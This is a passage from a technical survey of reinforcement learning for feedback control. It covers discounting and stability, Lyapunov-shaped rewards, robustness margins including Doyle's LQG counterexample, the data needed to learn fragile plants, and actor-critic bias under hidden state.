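The 0.1% figure probably depends heavily on the example, in which the optimal loop is only slightly unstable. In the one-dimensional plant with γ = 0.8, the lowest-cost stabilising gains have more than 2.6 times the optimal cost. They are also so close to the stability limit that a small modelling error could make the loop unstable. All three methods assume that the designer knows A and B and that the controller measures the full state without noise.

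### Rewards built from a Lyapunov function

Another remedy is to change the reward so that even a short-sighted policy is rewarded for stabilising the plant. The new reward can be based on a control Lyapunov function, which is zero at the setpoint and positive elsewhere, and which at least one available action reduces from every other state. Any controller that reduces this function at every step brings the plant to its setpoint. For the one-dimensional plant, V(x) = x² is such a function if the controller can push hard enough.

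Westenbroek and colleagues add the change in such a function, W(x′) − W(x), to the cost of each step. When γ = 1, the changes add up to the final value minus the initial one, so the optimal policy stays the same. When γ is below 1, the discounted changes add up to −W at the initial state plus a penalty of (1 − γ)W on each later state. This penalty offsets some of the future cost that discounting removes.

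The effect of W depends on its size. In the one-dimensional example, let W = wx². A controller that looks only one step ahead, with γ = 0, stabilises the plant if w exceeds 100. With γ = 0.8, w only has to exceed 56. If w is about 216, which makes W the optimal undiscounted cost, even the one-step controller has the ideal gain of 0.195. A small w has almost no effect, although x² is a valid control Lyapunov function at any scale.

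This suggests using a value function learned in simulation as W, which Westenbroek and colleagues did for a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. After pre-training in simulation, they needed only one 10-second run of real data from the physical cart to learn a robust controller. For a four-legged robot, they built W by hand from a very simplified model, and five minutes of real data were enough to learn precise tracking.

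Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, prove stability for a different reward. The cost of each step is

βV(x) + ρ · max(0, V(x′) − (1 − λ)V(x))

where β and ρ are positive weights. The second term penalises any step on which V fails to shrink by at least a fraction λ. The theorem assumes that V grows roughly like the squared distance from the setpoint and that some controller can shrink it by at least λ at every step. It also assumes that an optimal policy exists, with a finite and continuous optimal cost. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy brings the plant back exponentially fast from any state close enough to the setpoint, for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

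The proof is short. The controller that shrinks V by λ each time has a total cost of at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), so the optimal total J(x) is no larger. Each step costs at least βV(x), and therefore at least a fraction 1 − γ(1 − λ) of J(x). Since J(x) equals the cost of this step plus γJ(x′), it follows that

J(x′) ≤ (1 − λ) J(x)

and J is a Lyapunov function. The argument would work just as well with ρ = 0. What makes it work is that effort is free, so the policy never has a reason to save effort by letting a deviation grow.

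Practical rewards usually penalise effort, and Olkin and colleagues' second theorem, which covers that case, again requires a large discount factor. Near the setpoint, its condition amounts to (1 − γ)/γ < λ/c, where c bounds the effort cost of the known stabilising controller relative to its state cost. If λ = 0.1 and c = 1, γ must exceed about 0.91. For the one-dimensional plant, where effort is penalised very heavily, the theorem requires a γ of about 0.995 even with the best choice of stabilising controller.

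Olkin and colleagues also trained policies with these rewards. For a simple object pushed by a force, the learned policy stayed within the theoretical bound from 2,000 starting states. A simulated humanoid robot learned to go from standing still to a steady walk. The theorems do not fully cover the walking robot, because its feet hit the ground and its target is a repeating motion rather than a fixed point. They apply to an optimal or near-optimal policy but do not show that training will find one. Someone must also supply V, and there is no general method for finding it when the plant is nonlinear.

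### Several solutions to one equation

Many learning algorithms look for a value function that satisfies the Bellman equation, the condition that a state's value equals the lowest achievable sum of the immediate cost and the discounted value of the next state. The true value function is the only solution when there are finitely many states and the discount factor is below 1, but there can be others when the states are continuous.

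The one-dimensional plant shows this too. With γ = 1, the Riccati equation has the solutions P = 215.6 and P = −4.6. Both satisfy the Bellman equation, but the policy derived from the negative one makes deviations grow by 10.5% per step. With γ = 0.8, the solutions are 20.9 and −59.9, and neither gives a policy that stabilises the plant.

*Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) studies the general linear case. Without discounting, the Bellman equation for a plant with n state variables typically has at least as many solutions as there are ways to choose n items from 2n, which is 6 for two variables and 184,756 for ten. Exactly one solution stabilises the plant. With discounting, at most one does, and none does if the discounting is too strong.

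A neural network was trained on a two-dimensional linear problem until its mean squared error in the Bellman equation was below 0.0001. The network had found an unstable solution, and its policy made the state diverge. The solution it found depended heavily on its initial weights. A small training error therefore does not show that the learned controller works.

The proposed remedy is a network that always outputs zero at the setpoint and a positive value elsewhere, which excludes the negative solutions. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and of a drone, both this network and an ordinary one reduced the Bellman error, but only the restricted network learned to stabilise the system. The restricted network's stability guarantee holds only without discounting. For example, in the one-dimensional plant at γ = 0.8, the solution P = 20.9 is positive and is the true value function, but its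 policy is still unstable.

### When the controller cannot see the state

The stability results of de Brusse, Westenbroek, Olkin and You and their colleagues all assume that the controller observes the full state. For a linear plant with Gaussian noise and noisy readings, discounting can still make the system unstable, because the optimal policy applies the same discounted gain K to the usual Kalman filter's estimate. If deviations grow under A − BK when the controller observes the state, they also grow when it has to estimate the state.

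Bijl and Schön show that when an estimator must use one constant gain from the start, a designer can still calculate the control gain separately, but the best estimator gain depends on the discount and on the uncertainty about the initial state. Their bound on growth applies to the whole loop, including the estimation error. That error can grow without limit if the plant is unstable and the sensor is noisy enough.

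Discount annealing also works for some plants with hidden states. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods*, use it to learn a memoryless policy u = −Ky for a linear plant with output y, without knowing A, B or C. Their algorithm tries small random changes to K, estimates how they affect the cost, and raises γ once further changes bring little improvement. They prove that it finds a stabilising policy with high probability, provided that one exists and that the costs at these points stay bounded.

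A memoryless linear policy that stabilises the system may not exist. If an object slides without friction and the controller measures only its position, no such policy can stabilise it, because working out the velocity requires earlier readings. Even when stabilising policies exist, they can form separate groups that small changes cannot bridge, so the algorithm guarantees stability but may not find the best policy.

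Xie, Guay and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Output Feedback Learning Control for Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Regulation*, avoid discounting and give the controller memory. They cite a 2016 warning from Romain Postoyan and colleagues that some earlier controllers, learned from outputs with a discounted cost, might not stabilise the plant if the discount factor was badly chosen. Their own method learns the optimal undiscounted controller from recorded inputs and outputs, and tests stability without a model. Like the results of Bijl and Schön and of Zhang and colleagues, it applies only to linear plants.

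## How well does an optimal policy survive errors in its model?

An optimal policy's robustness to model errors depends mainly on whether it measures the full state. In continuous time, a linear policy that does so and minimises a quadratic cost keeps the plant stable at any actuator strength above half the modelled value, with no upper limit. An LQG policy, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, has no such guarantee. John Doyle showed in 1978 that an LQG policy can be optimal for its model and still destabilise the plant when the actuator is a tiny fraction of a percent stronger than modelled. The reward doesn't reveal this weakness, because it measures performance only on the modelled plant.

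### Gain and phase margins

The gain margin is the range of factors by which the actuator's strength can be multiplied without making the closed loop unstable. In the heated-room example, suppose the heater delivers m times what the policy commands. With a perfect thermometer, the optimal policy u = −0.5x multiplies the deviation by 1 − 0.5m at each step, so the room is stable for any m between 0 and 4. With a thermometer variance of 2, the optimal policy has to estimate the temperature, so it responds more gently to the readings. This makes this particular loop more robust, and the room is stable for any m between 0 and 10.

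Feedback pushes against an error, but a push that arrives half a cycle late reinforces it. The phase margin is the largest extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop tolerates at every frequency. The delay margin is the largest tolerable delay in seconds. MIT's *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026), a set of lecture notes, treats gain and phase changes as two special cases of a relative error δ, where the real plant's response is 1 + δ times the modelled one. Because δ can be a complex number, it can change both the size and the timing of the response.

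### The guarantee when the state is visible

Take a plant dx/dt = Ax + Bu with one actuator and the LQR policy u = −Kx. Imagine cutting the loop at the actuator and feeding in a sine wave with frequency ω and size 1. The wave passes through the plant and the controller and comes back as −G(ω), where

G(ω) = K (jωI − A)⁻¹ B

and j is the square root of −1. The loop is on the edge of instability if the returning wave exactly matches the one fed in, which means G(ω) = −1. The difference between the two waves is 1 + G(ω), and control engineers call it the return difference.

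*Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the guarantee from an identity due to Rudolf Kalman. With an effort weight of R, the LQR policy satisfies

|1 + G(ω)|² = 1 + (a term proportional to 1/R that is never negative)

The last term is never negative because deviations never lower the cost. Hence |1 + G(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency, so G(ω) is at least 1 away from the critical point −1.

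The margins follow from the fact that G is always at least 1 away from −1. Changing the actuator's strength by a factor m moves the critical value of G from −1 to −1/m. If m is greater than 1/2, −1/m is less than 1 away from −1, so G cannot equal it and the loop stays stable. An extra lag does not change the size of G, so it can cause instability only by rotating a point where |G| = 1 to −1. When such a point is as close to −1 as possible, it forms an equilateral triangle with 0 and −1, so the lag must be at least 60 degrees.

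The limit of one half is the best possible. For the plant dx/dt = x + u, the LQR gain is always above 2 but approaches 2 as the penalty on control effort grows. The loop is stable only if the effective gain exceeds 1, so when the LQR gain is close to 2, the actuator must have at least about half its modelled strength.

These margins can be better than those of a classical controller. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) compares three controllers for a magnet that levitates an object, all with similar peak commands. An LQR design with its gains multiplied by 3 had a phase margin of just over 80 degrees, compared with less than 30 for a proportional-derivative controller. A third design, which also used the full state but whose gains were chosen to set the speed of the response, had about 70 degrees. The proportional-derivative controller used only the measured position, which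 partly explains the difference.

The guarantee covers errors at the actuator, not every error in the plant. If the controller is fast, even a short delay can destabilise the loop. For dx/dt = u with a gain of 1,000 per second, the phase margin is 90 degrees, but a delay of 1.6 milliseconds destabilises the loop.

In discrete time, the margins approach the continuous-time ones as sampling gets faster, but no fixed margin holds for every plant. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully observed plant whose optimal policy fails if the actuator's strength rises by a fraction 2√σ, where σ is the effort weight. If σ = 0.0001, a rise of only 2% is enough.

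### Doyle's counterexample

Doyle's plant has two hidden states, one actuator and one sensor:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The same disturbance w, of intensity σ, pushes both states, and the sensor noise v has intensity 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal policy is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), and the Kalman filter corrects both estimates by d times the prediction error y − x̂₁, where

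f = 2 + √(4 + q)
d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Let q = σ = 60, so that f = d = 10. If the controller could measure both states, the loop would be stable with any actuator more than 0.2 times as strong as modelled. With the filter, the loop is stable only if the actuator is between about 0.93 and 1.01 times as strong as modelled.

To see why, let the actuator deliver m times the command. The error in the estimate, e = x − x̂, then follows

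de/dt = (A − LC) e + (m − 1) B u + noise

where L is the filter gain. When m = 1, the action drops out, which is why the estimator and the control rule can be designed separately. With any other m, the action adds to the estimation error, and the estimate in turn determines the action. This creates a feedback path that the LQG calculation did not include.

At m = 1.01, that path can hold the plant away from its setpoint indefinitely. This happens, for example, when the command is a steady 1, x₁ = 1.01 and x₂ = −1.01. The real force is 1.01, so neither state moves. The filter's estimates are x̂₁ = 1 and x̂₂ = −1.1, and its prediction error is 0.01. In the filter's model, a prediction error comes from either sensor noise or a disturbance that pushes both states equally, so the filter corrects each estimate at a rate of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. This cancels the change that its model predicts, so the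 estimates stay fixed too. Their sum is −0.1, so the policy keeps commanding a force of 1. The true sum is 0, and a controller that measured both states would apply no force. If the actuator is any stronger, the deviation grows without limit.

In general, the loop fails once m reaches 1 + 1/(fd). Both f and d are above 4 for every choice of q and σ, so this policy never tolerates a 6.25% increase in strength. Increasing either q or σ shrinks this margin. A larger σ raises d and pushes the margin towards zero, even if the designer assumed larger disturbances to get a more cautious policy.

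A PID controller with K_P = 50, K_I = 62.5 and K_D = 10, and a filter with a time constant of 0.01 on its output, stabilises the same plant as long as the actuator is more than about a third as strong as modelled. The plant is therefore not especially hard to stabilise robustly, and the optimal policy's fragility comes from optimising the LQG cost with this noise model. The PID controller's LQG cost is far higher because its derivative term amplifies sensor noise.

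### The same fragility in a reward maximiser

Venkataraman and Seiler tested whether a policy search using only the reward would find the same fragile solution. They converted Doyle's plant to discrete time, with a step of 0.1 seconds and both weights at 1,000, and posed it as a POMDP. The policy was a linear controller with two memory variables and four adjustable numbers, which can represent the LQG optimum exactly. They ran 100 steps of gradient ascent on the reward from each of 30,000 random starting points and kept the best policy.

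| | Exact LQG controller | Best policy from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per step | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Tolerated actuator strength | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070 degrees | 0.331 degrees |

The policy found by the search has a cost 8.3% above the optimum and is slightly more robust, but it still fails when the actuator is 1.1% too strong. A policy trained in a simulator could therefore fail on the real plant, and one trained on a single robot could fail on another of the same type.

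The search was more favourable than ordinary reinforcement learning. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the reward and its gradient exactly from the plant's equations, instead of estimating them from sample runs, and the random starting points came from a region that contained the optimum. The experiment therefore shows which policies the reward favours but not how a learner with limited data would behave. (Why gradient methods sometimes miss good policies is a separate question.)

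They found similar fragility in a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, even with a policy that had too little memory to represent the optimum. Across 25 searches, the cost was between 0.0075 and 0.0085, compared with an optimum of 0.0072. They measured robustness with the disk margin, a number m such that the loop tolerates gains between 1/m and m as well as a range of combined gain and phase changes. The margin was 1.009 for the LQG controller and between 1.013 and 1.31 for the learned ones, so limiting the memory gave a reasonably robust policy in only some of the searches.

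### Training on a plant that varies

To make the policy more robust, Venkataraman and Seiler propose multiplying the action by 1 + δ during training, where δ is a random number between −b and b. They tried values of b up to 0.4, with 20 repetitions at each value for Doyle's plant and 25 for the aircraft. In both systems, the disk margin rose and the reward fell as b increased, so a designer can use b to choose how much reward to give up for robustness.

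Adding more process noise is not a substitute, because it makes the margins in Doyle's plant smaller, as the formula for d suggests. Process noise does not depend on the action, whereas an actuator error is proportional to the action and so grows when the policy acts more strongly. Reducing the penalty on deviations helps in this plant, but Venkataraman and Seiler warn that in more complex problems it can be hard to tell which change to the reward will improve robustness.

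Another approach is to measure the margin directly. Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe (2019), in *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization*, tuned four gains that balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. To estimate a gain margin without a model, they scaled the controller's actions by different factors and checked whether the pendulum stayed up. Their algorithm searched for controllers with the best combinations of reward and margin, and they picked one from the middle of the range. They trained five controllers with each method in simulation and ran each one five times on a real pendulum in each of four conditions. The table shows how often the pendulum fell more than 20 degrees from upright.

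| Training objective | Normal | Noisy motor | Noisy sensor | 2 grams added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Reward and delay margin | 32% | 20% | 20% | 84% |
| Reward and gain margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The controllers trained with the gain margin also earned more reward on the real pendulum, because those trained on reward alone had been optimised for a slightly inaccurate simulator. The advantage was smaller for controllers trained directly on the hardware. With 5 extra grams and added noise, neither kind failed, and the reward-only controller earned more. With 9 extra grams, the reward-only controller failed every time, while the gain-margin controller never failed. This second test used only one controller of each kind.

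### How much data a fragile plant requires

If small errors in the model can ruin the policy, a designer who learns the model from data needs very accurate estimates. Lee and colleagues calculate how much data this takes. An experimenter records N runs of a linear plant that has an unknown parameter θ, and an algorithm then turns the recordings into a fixed linear controller. The excess cost is the controller's average cost minus the cost of the best controller for the true plant. For a single unknown parameter and large enough N, the expected excess cost is at least

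H / (4NF)

for some plant very close to the one of interest. Without the allowance for nearby plants, an algorithm could ignore the data and always return the right controller for one particular plant.

H is the Hessian, here the second derivative of the cost with respect to the value of θ used in the design. If that value is wrong by a small amount e, the excess cost is about He²/2. F is the Fisher information in one run, which measures how precisely the recordings determine θ. With N runs, the squared error of a good estimate averages about 1/(NF). Substituting this for e² gives an excess cost of about H/(2NF) for the simple method of estimating θ by maximum likelihood and designing the LQG controller for that estimate. This is twice the lower bound, so no other algorithm can more than halve the excess cost once data are plentiful.

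Lee and colleagues evaluate H and F for several fragile plants:

| Plant | What varies | Sensitivity H | Information F | Excess cost for a given amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Doyle's | Sensor noise and effort weight, both σ, shrink | 2048/σ^1.5 | About constant | Grows as 1/σ^1.5 |
| Output first moves the wrong way | A sensor coefficient ξ shrinks | Grows at least as 1/ξ⁷ | Grows at most as 1/ξ³ | Grows as 1/ξ⁴ |
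| Sensor hides the unknown parameter | A sensor coefficient s grows | 86s | 18.6/s² per step | Grows as s³ |

In the plant based on Doyle's, the unknown parameter is the actuator's strength. Dividing σ by 100 multiplies the data needed by 1,000, although the optimal cost hardly changes. A more precise sensor makes learning harder because the optimal policy relies on it more aggressively. Partial observation causes most of the difficulty. When the controller observes the full state, H grows only as 9/√σ. At σ = 0.0001, H is then 900, compared with about 2 billion under partial observation. Lee and colleagues call the example contrived, but they find the same rate of growth in a plant that is stable without control. They expect similar sensitivity in systems that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others.

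The last plant in the table has an optimal cost of about 28. With s = 100, the bound implies that reducing the excess cost to 1% of the optimal cost takes at least 4 million time steps of data. Adding random probing to the actions, with a standard deviation of 100, increases F almost a thousandfold, but F still falls as 1/s².

The bound still holds when the policy sees a window of recent observations, because the window adds no information about θ to the recordings the algorithm must use to choose the policy. The bound covers linear controllers with any amount of memory, but not nonlinear policies or adaptive ones that keep learning about the plant while they control it.

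More data cannot correct a model of the wrong form. In a variant of the Doyle-based plant, the designer fits one actuator coefficient from data and assumes a value for the other that is wrong by ε. The excess cost is proportional to ε²H however long the experiment lasts.

### What the remedies guarantee

Control engineers developed loop transfer recovery in direct response to Doyle's result. *Robustness with observers* (Doyle and Stein, 1979) describes how to adjust the estimator until the loop behaves almost as it would with full-state feedback. Engineers usually do this by designing the Kalman filter as if extra noise entered at the actuator, so that the filter relies less on its record of past actions. In Doyle's plant with q = σ = 60, this has the following effect.

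| Intensity of the fictitious noise | Tolerated actuator strength | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 8,000 |
| 100 | 0.74 to 1.09 | 13,100 |
| 10,000 | 0.41 to 1.55 | 78,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 to 3.11 | 1,390,000 |

As the noise grows, the range approaches that of the full-state controller, which tolerates any value above 0.2. But the cost becomes very large, because the filter responds so strongly to each reading that it passes sensor noise to the actuator. Recovery guarantees the full-state margins only in the limit, and the standard procedure does not work in general for plants whose output first moves the wrong way.

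H-infinity design replaces the average cost with a worst case. The designer limits the largest amplification, over all frequencies, from chosen disturbances to chosen signals. MIT's notes explain why this protects against model errors. Let

T(ω) = G(ω) / (1 + G(ω))

where G is now the response of the whole loop, including any estimator. A relative error δ can bring the loop to the edge of instability only if T(ω) = −1/δ at some frequency. If the size of T stays below 1/r at every frequency, the loop therefore tolerates every error of size up to r, including errors that change with frequency. For Doyle's plant with q = σ = 60, T has a size of 100 at zero frequency, which is why a 1% error is enough to cause instability.

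This guarantee requires a nominal model and a reliable bound r on its error. If several parts of the model are uncertain, the designer has to limit several responses at once. Like other worst-case designs, this one may also sacrifice average performance. For some plants, including some whose output first moves the wrong way, no controller can provide a large margin.

Domain randomisation trains a policy on many randomly altered versions of the plant. It needs only a simulator or a device whose behaviour the designer can vary. Venkataraman and Seiler's random actuator strength is a simple case. In principle, the method guarantees stability for almost every actuator strength in the training range if the policy's expected cost over that range is finite, because an unstable loop has an infinite long-run average cost. Real training loses this guarantee because it uses a limited number of finite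 runs. A slowly growing instability may add little to the cost before a run ends, and rare failures can lower the average reward only slightly, so the designer has to test the margins separately. Even the ideal guarantee covers only the variations used in training, so a policy that tolerates every actuator strength between 0.6 and 1.4 may still fail with a short delay.

Randomising the actuator's strength also changes which policy is optimal. The strength becomes another hidden constant, which a policy with enough memory can estimate and adjust to during the run. The fixed linear policies in Venkataraman and Seiler's experiments cannot do this, so each is a compromise across the whole range of strengths.

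## Does learning from reward find the controller that theory prescribes?

A program that learns from reward can miss the best controller because its policy class doesn't contain it or because its learning rule fails to reach it. The learning rule was the problem in Venkataraman and Seiler's policy search on Doyle's plant, which fell short of an optimum that its policy class contained.

Gradient methods reach the optimum for a linear plant when the controller observes its full state. If part of the state is hidden, the guarantees are much weaker, and one common kind of learner can start at a good policy and move away from it.

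### When the state is visible

In the heated room with a perfect thermometer and an effort weight of 2, the policy u = −kx has an average cost of

(1 + 2k²) / (k(2 − k))

The cost grows without bound as k approaches 0 or 2, where the loop stops being stable, and its slope is zero only at k = 0.5, the LQR gain. Gradient descent with small enough steps therefore reaches the optimum from any stabilising gain.

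With several states, the cost is no longer convex, so it might have other points where the gradient is zero. Maryam Fazel and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent still converges to the LQR optimum, even when it estimates the gradient from trial runs without a model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization in the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Problem*, describe this result as the starting point for later work. It relies on a property called gradient dominance:

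J(K) − J* ≤ μ ‖∇J(K)‖²

where J(K) is the cost of gain K, J* is the lowest possible cost and μ is a constant. If the gradient is zero, the cost must be optimal. The method needs a stabilising gain to start from, which discount annealing can provide.

The optimal gain is unique only if disturbances push the plant in every direction. Li and colleagues give an example with two states, where every disturbance raises one state and lowers the other by the same amount, while the actuator pushes both in the same direction. The best controller never has to act, so a range of gains has the same cost. A learner could settle on any of these gains, although they would respond differently to a disturbance missing from the model.

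Learning from reward may not be the most efficient method, even when it reaches the optimum. *Comparative Study of Q-Learning for State-Feedback LQG Control with an Unknown Model* (Liu, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) compares Q-learning with the classical approach to controlling an unknown linear plant with a visible state. The classical approach fits a model to the recorded data and solves the Riccati equation for that model. The paper proves that both methods converge to the optimal controller. With a maximum likelihood fit, the error of the classical approach approaches the Cramér–Rao bound, a theoretical lower limit on estimation error, so Q-learning can be at most slightly more accurate. The classical approach also needed less computation.

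### The landscape when the state is hidden

With a noisy thermometer, the best policy for the heated room needs one memory variable, m. A learner could search over controllers of the form

m(t) = a m(t−1) + b y(t)
u(t) = c m(t)

by adjusting a, b and c. The LQG policy has a = 0.25 and bc = −0.25. Only the product of b and c matters, since doubling b and halving c leaves every action unchanged.

The loop can be stable only if bc is negative, so b and c must have opposite signs. Any continuous path from positive b and negative c to the reverse passes through bc = 0, where the thermometer reading does not affect the heater and the temperature drifts. The stabilising controllers therefore form two disconnected sets. This does not hinder the search, because both sets contain the same policies, with the sign of m reversed.

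In *Analysis of the Optimization Landscape of Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Control*, Zheng, Tang and Li (2021) prove that this pattern is general. For controllers with as many memory variables as the plant has states, the stabilising set has at most two pieces, and a change of variables in the memory turns one into the other. If the plant is stable without control, the set has only one piece.

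Stationary points, where the gradient is zero, are a bigger problem. Suppose the room leaks heat, so only 90% of a deviation persists to the next step. Doing nothing now has a finite cost of 5.26, compared with 2.38 for the LQG policy. If b and c are both zero, changing b alone has no effect because the heater doesn't use the memory, and changing c alone has no effect because the memory is empty. Changing a has no effect either. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent that starts there never moves, even though changing b and c together, in opposite directions, would lower the cost.

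Zheng and colleagues prove that at every suboptimal stationary point, some part of the controller's memory is either unaffected by the readings or unable to affect the actions. Control engineers call a controller minimal if it has no such part, so any stationary point with a minimal controller is a global optimum.

A gradient method may still fail to reach such a point. In the leaky room with b = 0, c can grow indefinitely without raising the cost, so the search could keep drifting. Zheng and colleagues construct an example in which the cost near the optimum curves far more sharply in some directions than in others, which makes gradient descent very slow. Slow progress may partly explain why Venkataraman and Seiler's search, which took only 100 steps from each starting point, missed the optimum.

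### Other ways to search

The LQG optimum is non-minimal in some problems, so the result of Zheng and colleagues does not cover every case. Li and colleagues give a test that a stationary point passes if and only if it is globally optimal. In effect, the test checks whether attaching any additional linear filter to the controller could lower the cost, whereas the ordinary gradient covers only changes to the controller's existing constants. For LQR with disturbances in every direction, a controller passes this test exactly when its gradient is zero, but for LQG the gradient can be zero even though a suitable filter would help. They also show that any suboptimal controller can be improved by adding one memory variable with the right decay rate and then connecting it to both the readings and the actions.

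Their own algorithm searches over filters instead of a fixed list of constants. The cost is then convex in a suitable description, and they prove that the algorithm's cost converges to the optimum. But the proof assumes a known model, from which the two Riccati equations already give the optimum.

In *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input–Output-History Representation*, Sadamoto and Tanaka (2025) make the action a linear function of a fixed number of past actions and readings. With a policy of the form u(t) = αu(t−1) + βy(t), doing nothing in the leaky room is no longer a stationary point, because making β slightly negative lowers the cost. They add a small artificial noise with variance ε to the recorded history, and prove that gradient descent then reaches a point where the gradient of the original cost is at most proportional to ε.

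A small gradient does not guarantee a nearly optimal cost unless something like gradient dominance holds, and Sadamoto and Tanaka leave open whether it does. In their simulations, all 20 starting points led to the LQG controller. Li and colleagues say history-based methods are guaranteed to converge to the optimum, but Sadamoto and Tanaka's proof does not establish this, and it also assumes a known model.

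The discount annealing method of Zhang and colleagues works without a model, but it is designed only to stabilise the plant. It needs upper limits on how fast the plant's state can grow without control and on the sizes of B and C. The proof assumes bounded costs, which they verify only for a narrow class of plants with one actuator, although the algorithm also stabilised a simulated cart and pole outside that class.

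### A learner that leaves a good policy

These methods work with the gradient of the true cost, either calculated from a model or estimated from trial runs. Actor-critic methods instead rely on the critic's estimate of future cost, which can be wrong in ways that mislead the search. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculates this error exactly for a small linear plant:

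dv/dt = z + u
dz/dt = −z − 0.3v + noise

The controller measures v exactly but cannot measure z. In a heated room, v could be the temperature's deviation from the setpoint, and z an unmeasured flow of heat from next door that typically lasts about one unit of time. The controller takes a reading every 0.05 time units and holds its action constant between readings. The cost rate is v² + u².

The LQG policy, which estimates z from past readings and actions, has an average cost of 0.1989. The best memoryless policy, u = −1.649v, has an average cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4% higher, so a learner restricted to memoryless policies loses little performance.

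The learner in the analysis adjusts the gain k in u = −kv and adds random exploration with variance 0.09 to each action. Its critic estimates the future discounted cost as

θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂v²

and is trained to make the estimate at each reading match the cost of the next step plus the discounted estimate at the next reading. Each adjustment to k uses the critic's estimates. Averaged over the noise, the adjustment is zero only at k = 24.79. That gain is 15 times the best one and has a cost of 0.2964, 35% above the best memoryless policy.

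### How the critic goes wrong

At k = 1.649, each action removes 8.2% of the deviation. On average, z adds back almost the same amount, because otherwise the typical size of v would keep shrinking. Successive readings therefore have a correlation of about 0.996, and a critic given only v is fitted to data in which deviations seem to fade by 0.4% per step.

This greatly inflates the critic's curvature, θ₂. One step costs about 0.186v². The discounted square of the deviation appears to shrink by only 1.114% per step, so the total future cost comes to 0.186/0.01114, or 16.7, times v². Gözel gives the true curvature as 1.11, close to what the same sum would give if deviations faded as fast as the actions remove them. (The 1.11 counts only the cost of the deviation itself. Including the values of z that usually accompany it raises the figure to about 3, still far below 16.7.)

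The learner increases the gain k whenever the critic's estimate of the benefit from a smaller deviation exceeds the penalty for the extra effort, which here is roughly whenever the curvature θ₂ is larger than k. A θ₂ of 16.7 therefore pushes k up from 1.649. Most of the estimated benefit is not real, because reducing v does not remove z, which keeps v from fading. A critic that takes both v and z as inputs does not have this bias, and the learner then stays at the best gain.

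Raising k also raises θ₂, because effort costs more at a higher gain, so the learner keeps going. It can stop only because the controller acts at intervals. At k = 24.79, each action removes 124% of the deviation. This overshoot reduces the correlation between successive readings to about 0.56, so deviations no longer seem so persistent. With continuous control, the average adjustment would never reach zero. For short sampling intervals h, the stopping point χ = kh approximately satisfies

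sχ²(s + 2 − χ) = (2 − χ)²

where s is the exploration variance divided by the variance of the hidden disturbance. Here s is 0.3, which gives χ = 1.29 and a gain of 25.8, close to the exact value. Sampling twice as often roughly doubles the gain, while more exploration lowers it.

At such a high gain, the action almost exactly cancels z. The deviation stays near zero, but the effort penalty is close to the variance of z, 0.3. The best policy allows some deviation to save effort. The high gain also makes the loop less robust to modelling errors. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator is about 1.6 times as strong as modelled, compared with about 24 times at the best gain.

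The exact stopping point depends on the noise being Gaussian. Gözel simulated five disturbances with the same variance and persistence but different distributions, and the stopping gain ranged from 8.75 to 29.88. The cost varied much less, from 0.28 to 0.30.

### Looking further ahead

The critic's error matters less if the learner observes actual costs for longer before relying on the critic's estimate. Exploration is random and independent of z, so when slightly different actions are compared over many trials, the effect of z averages out and the effect of the actions remains. A learner that observes costs for only one step measures almost none of this effect directly and relies on the critic for the rest.

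Many actor-critic methods set this lookahead with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The average lookahead is h/(1 − βλ), where β is the per-step discount factor, here 0.9975. For different values of λ, Gözel calculates where the average adjustment is zero.

| λ | Lookahead (time units) | Cost at the stopping point | Excess over best memoryless policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2921 | 33% |
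| 0.984 | 2.7 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 14 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

Most of the improvement comes between λ = 0.98 and λ = 0.99. Across the plants Gözel tried, half of the excess cost disappeared once the lookahead was 1.9 to 3.4 times as long as the hidden disturbance typically lasts. So no single value of λ keeps the excess cost low for every plant. At λ = 0.97, the predicted excess cost is 29.6% if the disturbance lasts one time unit, but 3.9% if it lasts half as long.

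Even at λ = 0.999, the gain settles at 1.55 rather than 1.649, because the learner minimises a discounted cost while the comparison uses the average cost. Longer lookahead also adds noise, because sums of actual costs over many steps vary more than a critic's estimate.

### What happened in actual runs

The stopping points are calculated from the average adjustment, and Gözel does not prove that a learner converges to them. Six runs with λ = 0 started at the best gain, 1.649, and all moved away from it. After 1.2 million steps they had reached a gain of about 4.82, where the cost is roughly 14% above that of the best memoryless policy. Following the average adjustment exactly would have taken them to 6.02, but they lagged because the critic took time to catch up with each change in k. The runs support the predicted direction of movement but ended far short of the calculated stopping point,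 24.79.

Gözel also trained neural networks for 10 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm. Some networks received only the current reading and others the last 32. The table shows the median cost of five runs for each setting.

| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 0.3175 | 0.2338 |
| Last 32 readings | 0.3165 | 0.2265 |
| Memoryless prediction | 0.2921 | 0.2229 |

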